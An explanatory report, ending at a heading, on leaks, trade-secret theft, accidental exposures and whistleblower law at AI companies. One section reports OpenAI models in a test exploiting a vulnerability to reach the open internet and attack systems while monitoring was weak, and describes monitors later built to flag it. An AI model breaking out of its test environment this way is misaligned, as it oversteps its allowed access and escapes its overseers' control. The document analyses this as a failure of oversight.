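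Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in the week OpenAI dismissed him, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given what Altman had already promised, and said nobody had a good answer. The three had originally feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. However, the agreements mainly govern what the evaluators may see and publish, so an OpenAI employee worried about a new architecture still has little public guidance on whether to mention it to them.

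## Why do staff talk to reporters, and do crackdowns stop them?

Some staff go to reporters after warning their managers about a danger and concluding that nobody would act. Many others never publicly explain why they did it, because reporters' sources are usually anonymous. Meta and OpenAI both tightened their control of confidential information in 2025, but material from both companies has kept reaching the press. The crackdowns may have reduced leaks, but nobody can count the ones they prevented.

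### Google's "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company arguing that Google was losing its lead in AI. He thought the threat came less from OpenAI than from openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA, whose weights had leaked a month earlier. Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May, and Fortune (2023) named him as the author the next day.

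SemiAnalysis got the document from an anonymous person who had shared it on a public server on the chat service Discord and agreed to its republication. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote that they had verified the document and changed only the formatting and some links to internal pages. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion, and they and other researchers they asked disagreed with it.

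Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took the same position that July. *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real* quotes him as believing the memo was genuine. He hadn't read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions. Google does not seem to have announced any change because of the memo.

The memo was therefore authentic, but later events have weakened its argument. By October 2026 even Meta was keeping its most advanced model closed, which makes little sense for a company that thinks secrecy gives it no advantage. The public learned that an experienced Google engineer had serious doubts about the company's position, but did not learn Google's strategy.

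Nothing suggests that Sernau leaked his own memo. The person on Discord may have been a colleague or someone a colleague had passed it to, and their motive is unknown.

### The letter about Q*

In November 2023, as Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before it tried to remove him. They had warned of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story, *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

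The discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some researchers believed could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, according to *Before CEO Altman's firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, the South China Morning Post's copy of the agency's report. The model could reportedly solve mathematics problems only at about the level of a schoolchild. This excited people because such problems usually have one right answer, which a model that only writes plausible text will often miss, so solving them reliably may be a sign of reasoning.

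It is fairly certain that the Q* project existed, because OpenAI acknowledged it in an internal message, according to ForkLog's *Media*, a summary of the Reuters report. The letter's role is much less certain. The sources described it as one item in a long list of grievances, which also included worries about commercialising the technology before anyone understood its risks. The Verge then reported, citing an unnamed source, that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough. OpenAI did not publish a letter that would have settled the question.

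With so few details available, outsiders supplied their own. Some guessed from the name that Q* combined two known algorithms, Q-learning and A*.

The only unauthorized disclosure here was the conversation with Reuters, since writing to the board was not a leak. There is no evidence that the two sources were among the letter's writers, and their motive is unknown. They might have wanted to warn the public, or to defend the board when more than 700 employees were threatening to quit over its decision.

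### Meta's rules for chatbots

The Reuters report on Meta's chatbots had better evidence because the reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had the document. On 14 August 2025 he described a leaked copy of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

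According to Dawn's reprint of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, to make up medical claims that were untrue, and to write arguments for the racist idea that white people are more intelligent than Black people. The rules also included a caution that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal. That caution is reasonable in a document that sets a minimum, but it does little to justify the passage on children.

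Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. It announced no such change to the passages on medicine and race. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Mark Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in 2023, complained in a new letter that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta had acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions. But Markey's main point stands, because many people inside the company had read and approved the rules, and Meta changed them only when Reuters was about to report on them.

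Of the four leaks to the press discussed here, this one most clearly changed a company's conduct. It embarrassed Meta and caused it political trouble. A competitor would have learned something about how Meta trains its chatbots, though hardly enough to copy one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because documents like this are some of the best descriptions available of how a chatbot should behave.

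The source's motive is unknown. A worried parent or an employee with a grudge could have leaked the file.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The New York Times reported in 2026 that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack and were told that tests had to move fast. The House Democrats noted this report in their letter of 29 October.

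OpenAI's own account of the attack supports the substance of the warning. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, the company's models had been using a software vulnerability to reach the open internet, and an internal team had noticed. The test also lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone), an article on the report that the company published in August. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says more bluntly that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

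OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the usual safeguards on purpose, to find out how far the models could go. That explains why the models were willing to attack systems, but not why nobody was ready to stop them. A dangerous test needs more monitoring than an ordinary one.

The August report can't confirm the conversation itself. Whether the executives gave that answer depends on the newspaper's sources.

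OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring. According to Constantin, the company said on the day of the lawmakers' letter that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on monitors it had improved after studying the same attack. The attack would have forced changes even without the leak to the Times, so the leak deserves little credit for them.

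The two employees had used internal channels, but they may not have been the reporters' sources. A colleague who knew about the exchange could have described it. The source's motive is unknown.

### Why a source might choose a reporter

Platformer's June 2024 newsletter article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gives a reporter's explanation of why staff talk to the press. It describes a pattern across several technology companies in which idealistic employees run into roadblocks at work, and some of them then speak out, to a reporter or in an open letter. The company responds by breaking up their team and announcing that the team's work is now everybody's responsibility.

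The warnings about monitoring fit the first half of that pattern, and the Q* letter might. But a reporter's account of why sources talk is imperfect evidence, because sources have a reason to present themselves as idealists, and those who call about gossip or a grudge make a less flattering article.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4 Omni could launch that May. Three people told the newspaper this on condition of anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the story. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Fear explains why they wanted anonymity, but the story doesn't establish whether they talked out of conscience, frustration or something else.

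### Meta's dismissals

Meta warned its staff in January 2025 that it would fire leakers, and the warning was leaked. On 27 February the company told The Verge that it had dismissed "roughly 20 employees" for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. Its spokesman, Dave Arnold, said Meta tells new staff and periodically reminds everyone that leaking is against its policies "no matter the intent". *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information* (Roush, 2025) reproduced most of the statement, which did not identify what the employees had shared or with whom, and some of it may have been unrelated to AI.

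The 20 people Meta dismissed for leaking in 2025 were roughly one in 4,000 of its employees. This assumes a workforce of about 80,000, based on The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), which put the company's cut of about 8,000 jobs in the spring of 2026 at 10 per cent of the workforce. A penalty this rare can still deter staff if they think Meta catches most leakers, but it probably won't if they think it catches few.

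The blogger John Gruber (2025) doubted that fear was the right way to prevent leaks. He argued that employees at most companies keep secrets because they believe in the company's mission and want their team to succeed. This is only his opinion, but if he is right, leaks would continue at a company whose staff are unhappy.

In April 2026 Meta installed software on its American employees' work laptops that logged keystrokes and mouse movements and took periodic screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train its AI models, and said it never used the data for surveillance or to judge performance. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta paused it on 22 June, after a security review found that private conversations and performance records had been accessible across about 45,000 internal database tables. The programme had created a large new store of sensitive material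 that might leak.

Within weeks, somebody recorded Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, telling staff, "We fine and fire leakers all the time." He added that the company tended not to sue them but that he would like to. The workers' advocacy group More Perfect Union released the audio within days of the meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers*. Meta has not confirmed that the recording is genuine.

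### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025 mainly in response to the threat of espionage. The Financial Times reported in July that the company had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough staff vetting. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI denied that any specific breach had prompted the changes, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

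The main change for researchers was information tenting, in which only employees cleared for a project can use or discuss it. For example, The Decoder reported that staff working on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, developed under the codename Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had also been cleared. OpenAI also introduced biometric checks at some doors and kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection.

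These measures make weights and methods harder to steal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The measures would not have prevented this, because anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers without help from an employee.

The tents also seem to have covered only part of the company, because Reuters' sources described a widely readable code repository. This fits the 2025 reports if OpenAI put its most valuable projects in tents and left the rest open. One of those sources and OpenAI both said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

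In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to find leakers. The security team gives the tool the text of a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs, and the tool can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, it was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way. The Information's report was itself based on a leak from one unnamed person.

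A tool like this should work much better in a company with tents. Suppose a company has N employees, a fraction f of them can see the material behind any one story, and the same source is responsible for k stories. If access is independent from story to story, the number of innocent employees who could have seen everything is about:

N × f^k

If a company has 5,000 employees and half of them can see each leaked item, an average of 625 innocent employees would have had access to the items in three stories. If tents (restricted-access project groups) reduce that share to 4%, the average is 200 for one story and 0.32 for three, so the search will often end with a single name. These numbers are illustrative, and real searches are harder. Colleagues on a project have access to the same files, so their names will keep appearing together. The stories may also have several sources, and a source may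 have heard the secret at lunch without opening a file. An investigator who overlooks these possibilities could accuse an innocent person just for having had access.

OpenAI used more direct methods later in the year, when its investigators asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their phones. In November, after Reuters asked about its employees' old complaints, the company announced plans for its "next internal security sprint", according to NDTV.

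### Did leaks become rarer?

Leaks to the press didn't stop. Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules less than six months after the company announced its dismissals. Bosworth's remarks followed in July 2026, and a month later *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) used internal documents to describe how a reorganisation at Meta had collapsed. The report on Astra's architecture came more than a year after OpenAI introduced its new controls. The five people who described OpenAI's security to Reuters spoke some weeks after the company had dismissed three researchers over sensitive information.

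This is weak evidence about the crackdowns' effect. If Meta's dismissals had prevented 30 of the 60 leaks it would otherwise have had in a year, newspapers would still have printed internal documents regularly. A before-and-after count of published leaks would help a little, but it would also reflect how newsworthy the companies were, and both gave reporters far more to write about in 2026 than in 2024. IBTimes UK reported that Meta claimed progress in catching leakers, which does not necessarily mean it had fewer leaks.

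Crackdowns may also change who leaks. An employee who passes on gossip for fun has little to gain and will probably stop when colleagues start losing their jobs. Someone who believes that a product endangers children has a stronger reason to accept the risk. The threat of dismissal could therefore reduce the number of leaks without stopping the ones that hurt a company most. It could also make worried staff more careful to avoid leaving traces, for example by using personal phones. There is no published data on either effect.

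OpenAI's tents are even harder to judge by counting news stories, because they were meant to stop spies and rivals, who don't publish what they take. The tents could have worked well against theft even if they did little to stop leaks to reporters.

### What secrecy costs

The companies have a stronger case for strict rules than newspaper coverage suggests. A rival can use a leaked method whether or not the leaker meant well, and a security team can't reliably tell a sincere warning from an excuse. These are good reasons for Meta's phrase "no matter the intent". Elana Widmann, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, called protecting its technology, data and people "a matter of national importance", and the 2023 intrusion showed that outsiders can break in.

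None of the four press stories contained weights, code or a working method. The Q* report may have told rivals that a line of research was promising. The others revealed an engineer's opinion, some indefensible rules and an argument about safety. Companies could guard technical details closely and let staff speak more freely about other matters. The Astra report would remain a hard case, because a fact about the model's design was also a safety concern.

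Tight control also limits useful discussion inside the companies. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told a staff meeting that he would not address all of their questions because he saw no value in discussing things that would then leak, according to APH Networks' *Meta Cracks Down on Leakers, Fires Around 20 Employees*. Everyone at the meeting got fewer answers because of a few leakers. Google might have concluded from Sernau's memo, which circulated internally for about a month before it leaked, that it should limit discussion too. If engineers can't tell colleagues that the company's strategy is wrong, the company may take longer to find out when it is.

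Korbak, Balesni and Wang made a similar complaint about OpenAI in October 2026. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company and that current employees were afraid to speak (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since staff had watched colleagues lose their jobs without a public explanation of what exactly they had done.

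Some people inside the industry think companies aren't secretive enough. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Checks and restricted files slow research, which may be why OpenAI left so much code open for so long.

OpenAI can restrict access to a model's design with little harm to safety if the people who test the model for dangerous behaviour can still see how it works. Otherwise, the only employees who know about a risky design will be the ones whose job is to ship it.

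## How does confidential material leave through theft or by mistake?

In most of the documented theft cases, an employee allegedly moved files to a personal account, often while preparing to join or start another company. Mistakes tend to involve a setting that makes a private file public. Of the theft cases here, only that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has ended in a conviction. The others are lawsuits, untried criminal charges and a firing that the company has said little about. Microsoft and Anthropic admitted the mistakes described below.

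### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google in 2019 and had access to information about the data centres where the company trains its AI models. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

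The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. They would have helped a rival build the computing systems for training a large model, but they did not contain a finished model's weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office.

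The original indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). By February 2025 prosecutors had raised that to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors had not shown he meant to use them for his company or for China. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)).

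On 20 August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria set them aside because the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The timing of one of the government's main exhibits, Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, probably mattered. He applied in late 2023, months after the uploads stopped, so the application shows what he hoped to do with his knowledge by then but is weaker evidence of what he had in mind in 2022.

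Chhabria left the seven theft convictions in place. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

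Twelve days before the sentencing, the judge described the theft in a ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps he thought Ding was persistent in copying the files but bad at exploiting them. The convictions are for taking the secrets, so prosecutors did not need to show that anyone in China had built something with them.

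Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and said the sanctions came without prior communication, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry also objected to the sanctions (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The jury's verdict doesn't settle whether MiraclePlus invested, since the firm was not on trial.

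### Xuechen Li and xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI accuses Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of something similar. Its August 2025 complaint alleges that he uploaded confidential data to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. Li had planned to join OpenAI. xAI said the material included AI technology better than ChatGPT's, and it asked the court for damages and to bar Li from working at OpenAI while the case continued.

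These are one side's claims in a civil suit. Brittain reported in *Elon Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* that Li had not yet responded to them when xAI filed a second suit that September, against OpenAI. The second complaint alleged that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's source code and its methods for launching data centres. OpenAI called the suit harassment.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI twice. In February 2026 she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI tried again with new details about Li's recruitment, but in June she found that asking a candidate about past projects and working out where he would fit were routine parts of hiring (Bloomberg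 Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The judge's rulings concern OpenAI and do not decide whether Li took the files. Li could have copied everything xAI alleges he took without OpenAI asking for it or receiving it.

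### OpenAI's claims against a returning Apple employee

OpenAI made a similar complaint about Apple in October 2026, accusing a former employee who had since returned to Apple of transferring over 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files allegedly dealt with unreleased OpenAI hardware and included pictures of devices, engineering data and supplier details. Apple replied that its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information and asked for more specifics, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*.

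In November OpenAI included the accusation in a counterclaim. The employee had spent six months at OpenAI and seen details of a new device and plans for later ones. OpenAI speculated that, given the timing, stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". Apple denied using him to get the information (Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*).

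Apple sued OpenAI in the summer, and OpenAI countersued. Most reports date Apple's lawsuit to July, but CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* dates it to June. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI, kept an Apple laptop, exploited a network bug and downloaded files on unreleased products (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Vs Apple Explained*). Apple is also suing OpenAI's hardware unit, io Products, and OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, who worked at Apple for 24 years. All the defendants deny the allegations, and the trial is due to start in July 2027.

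OpenAI's defence is in tension with its counterclaim. It argues that Apple encourages its staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then prevents them from separating work from private files when they leave, so that Apple can accuse almost anyone of theft. If so, confidential files in a former Apple employee's personal account prove little about his intentions, and the same should be true for a former OpenAI employee. OpenAI's counterclaim would be stronger if its former employee had sent himself the files shortly before leaving, or had collected files he didn't need for his job. A court could check both from the dates on the files and OpenAI's access logs.

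### Bets on inside knowledge

An employee can also profit from a secret without giving a file to anyone. OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 who, according to an internal message from its executive Fidji Simo, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", where people bet on future events. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting WIRED, reports that the company did not reveal the employee's name or what the bets were. OpenAI confirmed that it bars staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, but it has published no evidence about the case.

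Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a company releases its next model by 30 June trades at 30 cents. An engineer who knows the launch is set for 20 June spends $10,000 on about 33,300 contracts. If the model launches on time, the contracts pay out $33,300, a profit of about $23,300. In practice, such a large purchase would push up the price, which could signal to the whole market that a launch by 30 June is likely. Other traders couldn't be sure, though, whether the buyer had inside knowledge or was just optimistic.

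US prosecutors have treated similar conduct at Google as a crime. In May 2026 they charged a software engineer there with insider trading, alleging that he had used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million betting on search trends on the prediction market Polymarket (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). The case concerns search data, not AI, and is still an allegation. But the charge shows that employees who bet on company secrets may risk prosecution as well as dismissal.

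### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company went to the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him.

The criminal complaint cites no footage of anyone planting the device because the room had no camera at the time, according to Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded him going in and checking behind the television. Prosecutors also say that someone used a chatbot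 account linked to his wife to ask how to build and hide a recorder, and that the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*.

His lawyer says he will fight the charge, and no court has tested the evidence. The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the matter a serious threat to national security, but the charge is intercepting conversations, which doesn't require prosecutors to prove a link to a foreign government. After the Ding ruling, that charge may be easier to prove than one that requires such a link.

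OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices around the building. If executives discussed a restricted project in front of the television, a recorder could capture the conversation despite file permissions and the information tents described in the previous section.

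### Microsoft's storage link

The mistakes happened while staff were doing work their employers wanted done. Researchers at Microsoft were publishing image-recognition models on GitHub and included a download link. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. The token should have given read-only access to the folder of models, but it let anyone who had it read, change or delete anything in the whole storage account.

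The cloud security company Wiz found the link in June 2023, while looking for data that companies had accidentally exposed. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' workstations that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could also have put malicious code into the published models, and the code would have reached everyone who downloaded them.

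The link had been public since July 2020. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but Microsoft staff renewed it with an expiry date in 2051. Wiz told Microsoft about the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later. Both companies described the incident publicly that September. Microsoft said that no customer data had been exposed.

Microsoft said its scans of public GitHub code for secrets had caught this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. It said it had corrected that fault and extended the scanning to tokens that last too long or grant too much access. These repairs fit the error fairly well, because the researchers' mistake mattered much less than the failure to correct it for three years.

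### Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026

Anthropic made two mistakes within a week. The first involved the software it uses to prepare its website. Files that staff uploaded to it were public by default, and anyone who searched the file store could find nearly 3,000 unpublished items. They included a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The draft called it the company's most capable model so far and warned about its hacking abilities.

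Two outside security researchers examined the material, and Fortune told Anthropic about it before publishing the story on 26 March. Anthropic closed off public access, blamed "human error" in the system's configuration, and confirmed that it was testing the model. Nobody has publicly established how long the drafts were accessible. The loss seems mostly commercial, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and published far more about its abilities than the draft had revealed.

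The second exposure, on 31 March, was more useful to competitors. Customers install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on their own computers. Developers normally compress such a program before release, which makes the code very hard for people to read. They also keep a debugging file, called a source map, that connects the compressed version to the original. Anthropic included the source map in a public release, so anyone could recover about 500,000 lines of the original code. A security researcher noticed this and posted about it on X the same day.

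The code showed how Anthropic turns a model into a working assistant, including how the program manages its instructions and tools, and revealed some features the company had not launched. It did not include any model weights. Anthropic withdrew the release within hours, but people had already copied the code to GitHub. After Anthropic sent a copyright notice, GitHub took down about 8,100 projects, many of which had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for all but one project and 96 copies of it. Meta had also made copyright claims against a large network of projects after its LLaMA weights spread. Neither company's claims had much effect on the people who already had the files.

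Anthropic told reporters that the release was a packaging error, not a security breach, and that it had exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that a manual step in the release process had gone wrong and that his team was automating more of the process, which should help prevent the same error. But Fortune reported that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so any changes Anthropic made then did not prevent a repeat.

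### Punishment for theft, repairs for mistakes

The companies went to court or to the police over most of the alleged thefts and repaired their own systems after the mistakes. The law explains much of the difference. Prosecutors in a trade secret case must prove that the defendant meant to take the secret for someone's benefit, and an engineer who forgets to remove a debugging file has no such intent. A court can also order a former employee to return files or stop using them, but the people who find a public link are usually strangers, so the company can only close the link and ask them to delete their copies.

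The division isn't complete. OpenAI called the FBI but also put a camera in its conference room, and Anthropic changed its release process but also sent legal notices. The severity of the response also doesn't match how many people gained access to the material. Ding went to prison over files that prosecutors did not have to show anyone else had used, while Anthropic announced no dismissals after an error made its source code available to anyone.

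Companies do seem to treat staff who make mistakes more gently than staff who disclose on purpose. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic publicly named the employees responsible for the exposures. Cherny wrote that the process, the culture or the infrastructure is to blame for such errors, never one person. Leniency has a practical benefit, because an engineer who realises she has published the wrong file is less likely to report it at once if she expects to lose her job. It gains the company nothing with someone who copies files to sell them, since he won't report himself under any policy.

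That argument is weaker when somebody shares material deliberately but believes it is allowed. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he checked his planning document for sensitive material before sharing it outside OpenAI. If OpenAI was right that a confidential line remained, he misjudged the rules, but he had tried harder to avoid the error than whoever left the source map in Claude Code. OpenAI still dismissed him. A company could reply that an employee who decides for himself what outsiders may see will probably do it again, while a faulty release process can be fixed. But clearer rules might also have prevented his error.

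Jasmine Wang's case fits the pattern less well. If her disputed account of the executive's email is accurate, reporting an error promptly did not protect her.

The public cases may also make companies look more forgiving than they are. Microsoft and Anthropic had to explain exposures that outsiders had discovered, and blaming a process was less embarrassing than blaming an employee. A company that catches a careless employee before anyone outside notices can dismiss that person quietly, and neither side has much reason to publicise it. Some of the roughly 20 people Meta dismissed in 2025 could have been simply careless, since the company said it punishes leaks "no matter the intent" and did not say either way.

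## What may staff lawfully disclose, and to whom?

Staff of American AI companies can generally report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities in confidence, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Their legal position is much weaker if they go to a reporter or an outside researcher, or if what worries them is dangerous but legal. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and since August the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. A national bill has been before Congress since 2025 but has not passed.

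A company can fire or sue an employee who discloses information, or ask prosecutors to charge her, and few laws protect against all three. Immunity from a trade secret claim, for instance, doesn't protect her from being fired. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a company doesn't have to prove a leak before firing someone.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

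Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company even when the criticism reveals nothing secret. Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that the agreement banned criticism for life and that even admitting it existed was a breach. People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

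Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The clause was so broad that it could stop a former employee from repeating criticism already published in a newspaper, and it did little to protect secrets that a non-disclosure agreement didn't already cover.

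Sam Altman responded in a post the next day, saying that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He called the matter "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" (reproduced in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then reported that company documents bearing Altman's signature gave OpenAI wide power to take back vested equity. The signature made his account harder to accept, although chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely.

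On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (Bloomberg News, 2024) reports that the company was also releasing most of them from the non-disparagement terms. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, an online forum discussion, pointed out that the company had not promised to release everyone, and that anyone still bound would be unable to say so. There is no evidence that OpenAI deliberately left out its critics, but secrecy about the agreements made that hard to check.

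### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for reporting wrongdoing.

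SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that required staff to give up whistleblower rewards.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, so the claim about the contracts remains an allegation. Even if it is correct, the rule only helps staff who have a possible securities law violation to report. An employee who thinks her company misled investors about a model's safety might qualify, but one who simply thinks the model is unsafe would not.

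### The "Right to Warn" letter

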